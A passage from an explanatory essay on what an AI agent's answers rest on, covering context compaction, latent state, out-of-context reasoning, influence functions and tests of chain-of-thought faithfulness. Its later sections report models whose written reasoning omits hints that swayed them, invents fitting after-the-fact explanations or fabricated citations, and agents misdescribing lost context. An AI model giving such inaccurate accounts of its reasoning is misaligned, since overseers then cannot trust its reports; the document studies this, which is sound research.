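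The simplest way to make room is *truncation*, which deletes the oldest messages. Compaction usually loses less, because a language model first summarises the conversation. But each round still loses information, and Waites warns that after several rounds an agent can lose track of what the user said at the beginning. Waites's system therefore lets the user or the agent *pin* a document, which the software then copies word for word into the new context.

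Many systems also delete a model's chain of thought after each turn and keep only its reply. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, report that this is the default for the two Qwen models they studied.

An agent can also save notes or whole documents outside its context, in a file or database. These have no effect on the model until the software or the agent copies them back into the context. *AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines several of these methods. It leaves recent messages intact and replaces older ones with a summary, storing the originals in an archive where the agent can look up details missing from the summary.

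### What removed evidence can still affect

Let *e* be the removed ledger, *c* everything in the context when the model produces its next output, and *y* that output. Suppose the weights are fixed and the system computes all activations afresh from *c*. Then

p(*y* | *c*, *e*) = p(*y* | *c*).

The equation means that once we know the context, knowing what the ledger contained doesn't help us predict the output, because the model computes its probabilities from the context and the weights alone. The random draw that picks a word doesn't depend on the ledger either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes the same sequence, in which the text processed so far determines the model's state and the state determines how likely each next token is. In a longer reply, each new word joins the context and the equation applies again. If the agent reopens the ledger,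 its contents are back in *c* and no longer count as removed.

The ledger can still make a difference by affecting what the context contains. Its overall effect is

p(*y* | *e*) = Σ*₍c₎* p(*c* | *e*) · p(*y* | *c*),

where the sum runs over all the contexts that compaction might produce. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software writes "two payments found" 90% of the time when the ledger lists two payments and 10% of the time when it lists one. The agent issues a refund with probability 0.8 if that line is in its context and 0.05 if it isn't. A ledger with two payments then leads to a refund with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725, and a ledger with one payment with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125.

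So replacing the ledger before compaction changes the probability of a refund by 60 percentage points, but replacing it afterwards has no effect on that probability. As with a chain of thought, an experimenter can test the ledger's influence by changing it before the software writes the summary, and the summary's influence by editing the summary.

If the system recomputes everything, evidence removed from a model's context can affect the model only through what it left behind. This follows from how the software works. For people and evidence they have forgotten, the same claim is only a plausible assumption.

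### Cached activations

Some systems don't recompute all activations after removing text from the context. Suppose that, after reading the ledger, the agent writes "I'll look at the next complaint now." If the system drops the ledger and its activations but keeps the activations for this later sentence, the ledger could still influence the refund, even though the remaining text doesn't mention it.

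If *k* stands for the activations the system has kept, the equation becomes

p(*y* | *c*, *k*, *e*) = p(*y* | *c*, *k*).

The ledger can still have an effect only through what remains, which now includes numbers that nobody can interpret just by reading the context. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of methods that store information in activations, describes systems that compress the cache, keep only selected parts of it or add to it. These systems may all need the longer equation.

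Ordinary caching doesn't preserve the influence of deleted text. Waites describes how some providers save the activations for the beginning of a conversation and reuse them when exactly the same text comes back. The text is still in the context, so computing the activations again would give the same numbers, apart from rounding. An experimenter who deletes a ledger should check that the system has also discarded the activations for everything that came after it, because those were computed with the ledger in the context.

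### What the refund is based on

Whether the refund is based on the ledger depends on what the summary preserves and on which view of basing we accept. The table compares four summaries, assuming that the system has recomputed all activations. On the *past-cause view*, a lost reason can still be the basis of what it caused, as Swain allows. On McCain's *non-transitive causal view*, only a direct cause can be a basis.

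| What the summary contains | Present-existence requirement | Past-cause view | Non-transitive causal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding: "two payments found" | The recorded finding | The ledger, through the recorded finding | The recorded finding only |
| Only the conclusion: "refund due" | The recorded conclusion | The ledger, if it led to that conclusion | The recorded conclusion only |
| A wrong finding: "two payments found", although the ledger lists one | The false finding | The false finding and whatever led to it, such as a misread entry or the bookkeeper's claim | The false finding only |
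| Nothing about the invoice | Something else in the context, or nothing | Something else, since the ledger did not cause the refund | Something else in the context, or nothing |

When the summary contains the finding, it seems best to say that the refund is based directly on the recorded line and indirectly on the ledger, because the line preserves the part of the ledger that supports the refund. If the bookkeeper writes that one of the two payments never went through, the agent can work out that no refund is due.

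Like the bookkeeper with the shorter diary entry, an agent whose context keeps only "refund due" may not be able to tell that her message matters. Its refund can still depend on the ledger, in the sense that a different ledger would have led to a different summary.

The wrong summary gives the agent the same context as the true one would, so a refund is equally likely, and nobody could discover the mistake by questioning the agent. The refund is still based on the summary, but the summary is false. If the software wrote "two payments found" only because the bookkeeper had claimed it, then even on the past-cause view the refund is based on her claim, not the ledger.

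If the summary leaves no record of the ledger, the ledger is not the basis for the refund on any view. The agent might have issued the refund because of a standing instruction to pay anyone who complains about a bill under £500. However, an omission can also serve as a record. If the software lists only invoices with a problem, the agent can infer that an unlisted invoice was in order. The agent might also have scheduled the refund before the compaction, while it could still read the ledger. In that case, the payment system holds the record, and the refund can go through without another decision by the agent.

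The present-existence requirement and McCain's non-transitive view lead to much the same conclusions here, but their conclusions differ if the supplier pins the ledger. Suppose the ledger stays in the context alongside the line "two payments found", and the agent uses only the line. The present-existence requirement no longer excludes the ledger as a basis for the agent's answer, but McCain's view still does, as in the earlier case where the assistant answered from a sentence it had written.

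### Notes that are wrong or out of date

Pinning the ledger doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. Mouseli and Moayedi tested how two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, use their own earlier notes when the evidence is still available. Each model had to move log files to an archive without touching any locked file. Occasionally, the model received a message that a file's lock status had changed, without the new status. The full history stayed in the context, so the model could always work out which files were locked.

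Deleting the earlier reasoning did little harm in eight-turn tasks, as long as the model reasoned again before each action. Without any reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one. When it reasoned before each action, the rate was 1.4 to 2.3%, with or without the earlier reasoning. Earlier reasoning mattered more in sixteen-turn tasks, where keeping it lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. The effect was probably small in the shorter tasks because the model had lost only its conclusions and could draw them again from the evidence.

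Notes had a larger effect when the model acted without reasoning. If a note correctly described a file as locked, keeping the notes reduced Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves of that file from 19 to 3 in 75 cases. But if a note described a file as unlocked and a later event locked it, keeping the notes increased unsafe moves from 10 to 31 in 75. Fresh reasoning reduced these unsafe moves to 21. Models, at least small ones, can follow a written conclusion over better evidence in the same context. In the refund case, a wrong summary could do more harm, because after compaction the context might contain nothing that contradicts it.

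Correcting the summary later may not be enough, as Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) argue in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They study agents that save lessons from one task and use them in the next. A wrong lesson affects what the agent does, and a record of those actions goes into memory. Even after somebody deletes the lesson, the agent can draw it again from that record. Similarly, the supplier might correct "two payments found" but keep a log entry reading "refunded £400 for duplicate payment". A later summary could then describe the bookkeeper's firm as a customer that pays twice.

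Wang and colleagues propose keeping the raw records and discarding the lessons after each task. This method had the highest average success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and test environment. Their evidence that mistakes return in this way is weaker because it consists of associations between earlier and later lessons.

### When an agent loses its plan

Agents often write a plan at the start of a task, and software may later remove it to make room in the context. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how much a model's activations depend on whether the plan is in the context. Their main experiment used Llama-3.1-70B on 80 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation where an agent might have to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere. They asked the agent for a step-by-step plan before its second action.

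They then used a method they call *replay pairing*. In one version of the history, the request for a plan and the agent's reply stayed in the context. In the other, they removed this exchange but replayed the same actions, observations and written thoughts. Just before each action, they compared the activations in the two versions, using

contrast = 1 − cos(*h*₁, *h*₂),

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the lists of activations with and without the exchange. The contrast is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as the directions diverge. Before the plan, when the histories were the same, it was below 10⁻⁸.

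The average contrast across 15 layers of the model fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 one cycle of action and observation later. In Llama-3.1-8B, tested on 20 tasks, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068. In an exploratory test of Qwen3-32B on 15 tasks, however, the contrast grew over time and reached about 0.13.

The plan can still influence the agent when the contrast falls. The agent chose its first action with the plan in its context, and its written thoughts may repeat parts of the plan. The action and thoughts both remain in the version without the exchange, so they can carry the plan's influence. Replay pairing measures only the extra difference that the original exchange makes when these later records are already in the context. The two histories also differ in length and word positions, so some of the contrast may come from those differences rather than the plan's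 content. Because the method compares activations, it doesn't show whether the agent would have acted differently without the exchange.

Mehta and Datta also separately tested what happens when software actually shortens the context. They again used Llama-3.1-70B, running each of 30 ALFWorld tasks five times.

| What stayed in the context | Successful runs out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Full history | 85 (56.7%) |
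| Standing instructions and the four latest messages | 33 (22.0%) |
| The same, plus the original plan | 31 (20.7%) |
| The same, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 37 (24.7%) |

Keeping the plan did not restore the lost performance. Presumably the agent also needed to know which rooms it had searched and what it had moved. Mehta and Datta warn that "a fading hidden-state contrast is not permission to evict the plan". They recommend keeping a broader record of the task, including its goal, constraints, important results and unfinished steps. They treat the success rates as descriptive because the results for individual tasks no longer exist and the shortened contexts differed in size.

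### Numbers and words that models claim to have in mind

An agent might tell the auditor that it had already decided on the refund before the compaction, although it never wrote the decision down. Several experiments have tested a simpler version of this claim, in which a model says it has secretly chosen a number or a word.

*There is no one there*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test devised by Gunnar Zarncke. He asks a model to think of a number between 1 and 100, and the model replies that it has chosen one. With randomness turned off, the experimenter can go back to that point and ask a different first question about the number. In one continuation, a Mistral model said its number was greater than fifty, and in another it said the number was fifty or less. The conversations were identical until the question, so the model had not settled on a number that determined both answers.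 The post reports the same result for Claude Opus 4.6.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used a statistical version of this test on 17 models. The model "thinks of" a number from 1 to 10, and the experimenter asks about a single number in each conversation, with 200 conversations for each number. If the model has always chosen exactly one number and answers honestly, then

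Σ*ᵢ* P("yes" to "is it *i*?") = 1.

Twelve of the models answered "no" to almost every question, so their sums were about 0.2 or less. Even a sum of 1 would not prove that a model had chosen a number. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085 with ten numbers to choose from, but 2.18 with three. Models answered "yes" most often to seven.

In another of their tests, the model secretly picks an object and answers up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it is heavier than a cat. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a stored object. But many of the contradictions must have another cause, because GPT-4o still avoided contradicting itself in only 27.5% of games when the researchers named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings of size, weight and so on.

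In a cleaner comparison, Shkolnikov told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked what they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. But when the context already contained a statement such as "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, found the same difference in a game where the model picks a secret word and the player guesses its letters. After four turns, they split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the letters so far. A game counted as consistent if the model confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. They also ran a version in which the model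 played a patient with a secret illness. Four models that saw only the public conversation were consistent in 2 to 26% of games. When the software made them rewrite a private note every turn, they were consistent in 76 to 100% of Hangman games but only 18 to 96% of illness games.

They also give a proof that a model restricted to the public conversation can't play properly. Suppose "jazz" and "fuzzy" both fit everything said so far, and the player asks a question that has a different correct answer for each word. The model's probabilities depend only on the conversation, so they are the same whichever word is the secret and can't be right for both. This is the screening equation with the secret word in place of the removed ledger.

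The proof assumes, however, that the same conversation could be consistent with different secret words. A model that always chose "jazz" when asked to play could recompute its choice every turn and never contradict itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that a model could in principle pick a number while processing the request, encode it in its activations and refer to it later. So the experiments show that the tested models usually don't settle on an unwritten choice, but they don't rule out a model that could. A choice that varied from one game to the next would still need a record, in text or in activations that the system keeps.

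### What the agent can truthfully tell the auditor

An agent may fail to detect that information has been removed from its context. To test a compaction system, Waites set it to compact after a single message, then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction. The agent answered no. It described the summary in its context accurately but explained it as a briefing it had received at the start of the conversation. Waites then added the number of compactions so far to the context, and the same model correctly answered that there had been one.

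This is one developer's account of one exchange, so it doesn't show how often agents make the mistake. The mistake can arise because a context that begins with a summary can look just like one that begins with a briefing, and a model can't distinguish between two histories that lead to the same context. The supplier's agent can reliably report that it has lost the ledger only if something in its context shows that the ledger was removed.

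If the context contains the note "two payments found" and a marker showing that the ledger was removed, the agent can truthfully write, "My notes record two payments, but I can no longer read the ledger." It could also write "the ledger lists two payments", as people often do when working from notes, but the auditor may think the agent has just checked the ledger. It shouldn't add the payment dates, because its notes don't contain them. If the notes contain only "refund due", the agent can honestly say only that they record a conclusion and no reason.

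The agent could easily give a reason anyway. Shkolnikov let his models pick an option at random, put the choice into the conversation and asked them to explain it. They gave explanations that fitted the choice. When the context had contained a reason from the start, they gave that reason instead. The supplier's agent might likewise repeat a recorded reason or produce a new one that fits the refund, and the auditor couldn't tell which without seeing the context.

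If the supplier has kept an archive, the agent can reopen the ledger. If the ledger lists two payments, the agent can report them and has a good reason to stand by the refund rather than reverse it, as it should if there was only one. But it had not reopened the ledger when it sent the money. A more accurate reply would be, "I issued the refund because of a note that read 'two payments found'. I have now reopened the ledger, which lists payments on 3 and 17 March." Even this reply could be wrong about why the agent paid, since it may have ignored the note and acted only on the bookkeeper's request. The supplier could check by restoring the context from just before the refund, deleting the note and seeing whether the agent still pays.

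## Evidence met only in training

Suppose the bookkeeper asks how often small firms pay the same bill twice. She attaches no documents, and the assistant has no search tool. It answers "about one invoice in 200" and cites a 2019 survey of company accounts. The survey could have affected this answer only through training, months earlier, if the developer trained the model on a copy. An auditor can't test for that effect by restoring an earlier context or deleting a note.

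At least four different histories could lie behind this reply:

- *The survey shaped the answer.* Training on the survey made the model more likely to give this figure.
- *The answer came from other texts.* The survey was in the training data, but the model would have given the same figure without it, because dozens of accounting blogs repeat it.
- *The model gets the survey wrong.* The survey was in the training data, but its figure was one invoice in 2,000, or it covered only hospitals.
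- *The survey does not exist.* The model produced the kind of title and year that usually accompany such a claim.

The bookkeeper can catch a misquoted or invented survey by looking it up. But if the survey exists and contains the figure, reading it won't tell her whether the model's answer came from the survey or the blogs. The blogs may also have taken the figure from the survey, in which case the answer would be indirectly based on the survey even if the developer had never trained the model on it. And if the survey is invented, "one in 200" could still come from the blogs and be right.

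### Conclusions drawn from separate training documents

Perhaps no training document contained the figure. One document might have stated that a typical small firm receives 2,000 invoices a year, and another that it pays ten of them twice. A model that combined these facts without writing out the division would be doing *out-of-context reasoning*. Owain Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines this as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when the reasoning is not in the context. His example is a model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" when asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model presumably combines the facts that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won the prize that year.

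In an earlier talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* (2023), Evans described two ways this could happen. The model might retrieve the premises one after another while it computes the answer, or training might already have combined them, leaving only the conclusion to retrieve. Similarly, a summary might record "two payments found" or only the conclusion, "refund due". If training has already combined the premises, the model doesn't need to use them when it answers.

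Early experiments found only a weak ability of this kind. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. They *fine-tuned* GPT-3 (trained the existing model further) on descriptions such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", without any examples of Pangolin's replies. Then they asked the model to reply as each chatbot. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, a difference the researchers attribute to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, accuracy rose to 17%. The best model scored 9% on a harder version, in which the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two documents.

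Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the design. Because the chatbots are invented, the model could not have learned what Pangolin does from any other text.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, spread the evidence over thousands of documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single distance identifies the city, but together they show that it is Paris. The fine-tuned models did better than the baseline on questions about the unknown places, such as which country each was in and what people ate there. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was given up to 200 of the training examples in context, without fine-tuning or written reasoning. The researchers infer that the model probably learned the city's identity during fine-tuning, rather than working it out from remembered distances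 when asked. The method was unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complex patterns.

Model size also mattered in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025). GPT-4o could use facts it had learned about invented chatbots to infer which of them had produced sample replies, though not for every behaviour tested. GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability.

### Known facts that models fail to combine

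A model can learn two facts and still fail to draw a conclusion from them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in. The training data included questions of this form, with answers, for 450 other couples. The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance.

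Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. It also succeeded about 20% of the time when the second fact was a real one from its earlier training. For example, the first fact could be that an invented woman's favourite programming language was Scala, and the second could be who created Scala.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that learning "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an output, while the second step needs it as an input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found this kind of mismatch in a small model they trained from scratch on symbolic facts. The model's lower layers, which process the text first, correctly worked out the intermediate entity, but its upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished result into an output and could not look up a further fact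 about it. The model combined two facts reliably only if it had already used the second one as a second step in its training examples. Reusing the same weights for the lower and upper layers fixed the problem in their tests.

That remedy may not carry over to ordinary training, in which a model learns to predict every token of a text, not just the answers to questions. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained models this way, including one that reused its layers. The models answered almost no two-step questions whose intermediate entity had not appeared in a two-step training example. Two versions of a new design were almost perfectly accurate when trained only on answers. When the new design was trained on every token, however, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though the model could still recall both facts.

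In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared how well models combine facts given in the context with how well they combine facts learned in training. They asked questions that link several real facts, such as what year the director of *Jaws* was born, and kept only those for which the model knew every link. For the test in context, they replaced the real names with invented ones and added 16 decoy chains. With written reasoning turned off, models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered every two-step question correctly from the context but only 37 to 64% from memory. With four or more steps, they answered at most 12% correctly from memory. Even with the facts in the context, they answered only 4 to 29% of six-step questions correctly.

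Even when a model answers correctly from memory, it may not have combined facts, because a training document could have given the director's year of birth in a sentence about *Jaws*. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues address this by excluding questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

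Out-of-context reasoning can also produce false conclusions. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue from experiments on five models that models draw both correct and false conclusions from newly learned facts by the same mechanism, associating concepts. The conclusions tend to be correct when the concepts are causally related and false otherwise. This mechanism might lead a model to describe an institute's survey of small firms as a survey of hospitals if the institute usually studies hospitals.

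### Estimating the effect of one document

The most direct way to measure a document's effect is to train the model twice, with and without it. Berglund and colleagues did this on a small scale by fine-tuning one version of LLaMA-7B on all their chatbot descriptions and another on the same data without the descriptions of one chatbot, Pangolin. They then trained both versions to write film reviews as Pangolin, with a small reward for positive reviews and a much larger one for writing in German. After 500 updates, the version trained on the Pangolin descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time, while the other never learned to get the larger reward.

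Repeating a large model's whole training without one survey would be far too expensive. *Influence functions* are a way to estimate what would happen, and *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes them as approximating the effect of removing a training example without retraining. Let *θ* be the model's trained weights and *f* a measure of its output, such as the logarithm of the probability that it answers "one in 200". Let *ℓ* be the *loss* on the survey, a measure of how badly the model predicts the survey's text. The influence of giving the survey slightly more emphasis in training is

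influence = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*(*θ*).

- ∇*ℓ*(*θ*), the gradient of the document's loss, lists how that loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Training reduces the loss by moving the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- *H*⁻¹ is the inverse of the *Hessian*, a table of how sharply the average loss on all the training data curves as the weights change. The inverse converts the survey's push on the weights into an estimated shift, which is larger where the rest of the data constrains the weights less.
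- ∇*f*(*θ*), the gradient of the output measure, lists how *f* would change if each weight increased slightly. The superscript T means that the formula multiplies each entry by the matching shift and adds the results.

Suppose a model has a single weight, ∇*ℓ* is −0.6, *H* is 4 and ∇*f* is 2. The influence is −2 × ¼ × (−0.6) = 0.3, so more emphasis on the survey would make "one in 200" more likely. If the survey is one of 1,000 equally weighted documents, removing it would lower *f* by about 0.3/1,000, or 0.0003. If the rest of the data constrained the weight ten times as tightly, so that *H* was 40, the influence would be 0.03.

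This estimate is approximate for large models. The formula assumes that the training loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point and that training has reached it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that the loss of a neural network doesn't have this shape, so influence functions estimate a related quantity, roughly the effect of giving the document more or less weight while keeping the model close to its trained state.

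The Hessian also has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 8 billion weights it has 64 billion billion entries, far too many to compute or invert. Researchers therefore use simplified versions, such as EK-FAC, which they can apply to each layer separately. For the case study in *Usable XAI* (2024), researchers calculated once the part of the formula that depends on the answer, then reused it for every training document. They still needed a gradient for each document, and *LoRIF* (2026) identifies storing or recomputing these gradients as a separate bottleneck.

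In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied EK-FAC to four models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. These models had not yet had the further training that produces an assistant. Grosse and colleagues therefore caution that their results help explain how a response became part of a model's repertoire, but not why the final assistant gave that response instead of another. We would need that second explanation to learn whether an assistant answered "one in 200" because of the survey.

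A document's influence can be low because other documents, such as fifty blogs in the survey's case, would have produced the same answer without it. High influence doesn't show that the answer was based on the document's content. The survey might make "one in 200" more likely just by training the model to write rates as "one in" some number. To check this, an experimenter could train a small model on a copy of the survey that gives the rate as one in 50 and see whether its answer changes to match.

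### Matching text and trained citations

If the developer has published the training data, a search tool can find passages that match the wording of an answer. A search might show that the survey was in the data and contained the figure, so the assistant neither invented nor misquoted it. But a match doesn't show that the survey influenced the answer, because every blog that repeats the figure would match as well.

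A document can also influence an answer without containing it. No document in the City 50337 experiment stated that the city was Paris, so a search for that sentence would find nothing. Influence functions could in principle detect the effect of the distances, though each distance might contribute very little.

Developers can also train a model to name its sources. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, taught a model to associate each document's contents with a unique identifier, then to cite that identifier when asked for a source. In experiments on synthetic data, the model learned to attribute its knowledge to the training documents without becoming much worse at predicting text. These results depended on augmenting the training data, much as Berglund and colleagues' results depended on paraphrases.

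This might reduce invented or misattributed sources, but it wouldn't necessarily show which document produced an answer. Suppose a model learns "one in 200" from the blogs, and the developer later trains it on the survey with an identifier attached. The model might then cite the survey. The citation would be correct, since the survey contains the figure, but the model would have given the same answer from the blogs alone.

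### A past cause that is no longer a separate reason

If the survey did shape the answer, it did so only through the changes it made to the weights during training, just as the ledger could affect the output after compaction only through the note "two payments found". The supplier could delete that note without changing anything else, but nobody can simply delete the survey's effect, because many other documents adjusted the same weights.

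The weights preserve the survey only in this mixed form. On Swain's account, the survey can still be a basis of the answer because it was one of the answer's causes. Under the present-existence requirement, only what the weights retain can be the basis, which might be the figure alone or the figure with the survey's title and method.

What a model retains of evidence from its training may work as a reason for some purposes and not others. In his 2023 talk, Evans described models that had learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name Pfeiffer's son. They could easily have named him if the same sentence had been in the context. Likewise, a model may be able to recite the survey's figure but not use it to estimate how many of a firm's 6,000 invoices are duplicates, unless it first writes the figure down.

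The model resembles Sally, who remembers that broccoli is healthy but has forgotten the newspaper article that taught her so. A text had a lasting effect on both, and neither can consult it now. But Sally understood the article and believed it, so her belief was based on it at least when she formed it. Training adjusts a model to predict a text whether it is a careful survey, a tabloid story or a novel, so the model may never have held the figure on the basis of the survey.

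Training can nevertheless make a model sensitive to how reliable its sources are. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented news outlets. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also showed which outlet was right. When one outlet was right 75% of the time, the model gave that outlet's description of the other 20 chatbots 92% of the time. However, each description came with the outlet's name, and the model only had to recall descriptions, not act on them.

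The comparison with Sally also fails when somebody asks for the source. A person who has forgotten where she learned something often can't name one, but a model can produce an author, title and year from general patterns in citations. A detailed citation is therefore weak evidence that the model has retained anything from the survey.

### Weighing evidence and reproducing answers

Owain Evans distinguishes weighing the evidence for a claim from reproducing an answer people have written down. He thinks a model that answers without written reasoning usually reproduces an answer from human texts, especially texts resembling sources that proved truthful in its later training. If asked for evidence, the model may give a sound argument, but that argument didn't cause the answer. He compares this to the many people who can state Fermat's Last Theorem but have never worked through the proof. Evans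 presents parts of this account as speculative and had models of the GPT-4 generation in mind.

He allows that such a model may combine many people's answers and give more influence to reliable sources, which can be more accurate than copying any one of them. He also allows that it might do some reasoning internally. His 2023 talk included a test in which GPT-4 had to decide which of two people was born first. GPT-4 knew the birth years, but its accuracy was barely above chance when the births all fell within ten years, and 71% when they fell between 1900 and 1950. The newer results on combining facts also suggest that models can do some reasoning without writing it down, but much less reliably than when the facts are in the prompt.

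An answer reproduced from human texts can still have a good basis. If many competent accountants have written that firms pay about one invoice in 200 twice, their testimony is a reason to believe it, just as mathematicians' testimony is a reason to believe Fermat's Last Theorem. But the assistant would be relying on what accountants have written, not on the survey's data. By citing the survey, it makes the answer look as if it came from examining those data.

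Without access to the survey, the assistant could more accurately write, "I recall this figure, and I think it comes from a 2019 survey, but I haven't checked."

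## Tests of whether written reasoning determines the answer

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, an experimenter can change the question or the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the bookkeeper's ledger is in the context again. Before answering "paid twice", the assistant writes, "The ledger lists payments on 3 and 17 March against the same invoice." It doesn't mention her remark.

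This reasoning could misrepresent the basis of the answer in two ways. It *omits* a reason if the remark helped produce the answer, and it gives a *false* reason if the two entries did not help produce it, even though the ledger does list both payments. Either failure can occur without the other. For example, if the assistant relied on both the remark and the entries, its reasoning omits the remark, but the entries are still part of the basis for its answer.

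Researchers often call both failures "unfaithfulness", although most tests can detect only one of them.

| Test | Omitted reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Add a hint to the question | Detects omission of that hint | Can't detect them |
| Cut short, replace or alter the reasoning | Can't detect them | Detects reasoning that makes no difference, but a second route to the answer can hide its effect |
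| Resample a single step | Can't detect them | The same, for that step |
| Ask the reversed question | Suggests that something is missing, but not what | Gives indirect evidence |
| Read and steer activations | Can reveal an influence that bypasses the reasoning | Needs a second test that alters the reasoning |

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning more often where a model's initial belief was weak, and reasoning that left the answer unchanged more often where that belief was strong. The two failures may therefore tend to occur on different questions.

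### Hints that change the answer

In an experiment that many later ones imitate, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023). According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the models often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning argued for the chosen option and never mentioned the pattern. As nostalgebraist explains in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), this result is evidence against a simple picture in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning alone leads to the answer.

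Later experiments usually add an explicit hint to the question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a version in which the experimenter first asks a question without a hint and records the answer. She then picks one of the other options at random, adds a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and asks again. Cases in which the model doesn't switch to the hinted option are excluded. Each remaining case scores 1 if the reasoning mentions the hint and 0 if it doesn't. A second language model usually does the scoring, because a search for the word "professor" would also count reasoning that mentions the professor only while checking a finished answer. Other hints include a user's opinion, a tag in the question's metadata that gives the answer, and black squares that mark the correct option.

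Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran hint tests on two *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long reasoning before answering. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a rate under 20% for the same experiment, presumably because it summarises a different part of the results. In another experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, only 7%. Because these rates vary so widely, a disclosure rate is of little use without details of the hints and questions that produced it.

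Some switches would also have happened without the hint, because models choose their words partly at random. Let *p* be the rate at which a model switches to the hinted option when it sees the hint, and *q* the rate at which it switches to that option when somebody simply asks again. If the reasoning never mentions a hint in the chance switches, then

corrected disclosure rate = raw disclosure rate ÷ (1 − *q*/*p*).

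Suppose, with invented figures, that *p* is 20%, *q* is 5%, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 30% of switches. A quarter of the switches would then be due to chance, so the corrected rate is 0.30 ÷ 0.75, or 40%. Without the correction, the test penalizes the model for not mentioning hints that had no effect. Turning off random sampling doesn't fully solve this, because any added sentence might change the answer. A neutral sentence of the same length would be a useful control.

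Training can make a model rely more on hints that its reasoning doesn't mention. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned arithmetic from problems with hints, 75% of which were correct. Training rewarded correct answers, and as it went on, the model followed wrong hints more often, but its reasoning still seldom mentioned them. The model had learned that the hints were usually right, and training didn't reward it for disclosing that it used them.

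### Reasoning shaped by a hint it doesn't mention

A model can leave out a hint that influenced it and still base its answer on the evidence it cites. If the bookkeeper's remark only directed the assistant to the two entries, the answer is still based on the ledger, even though the reasoning omits the remark.

Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. Let p(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model has question *x* and reasoning *c*. Let *x*ₕ be the question with the hint, and *c*ₕ the reasoning that the model writes when it sees the hint. Then, averaging over questions,

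direct effect = p(*x*ₕ, *c*) − p(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = p(*x*, *c*ₕ) − p(*x*, *c*).

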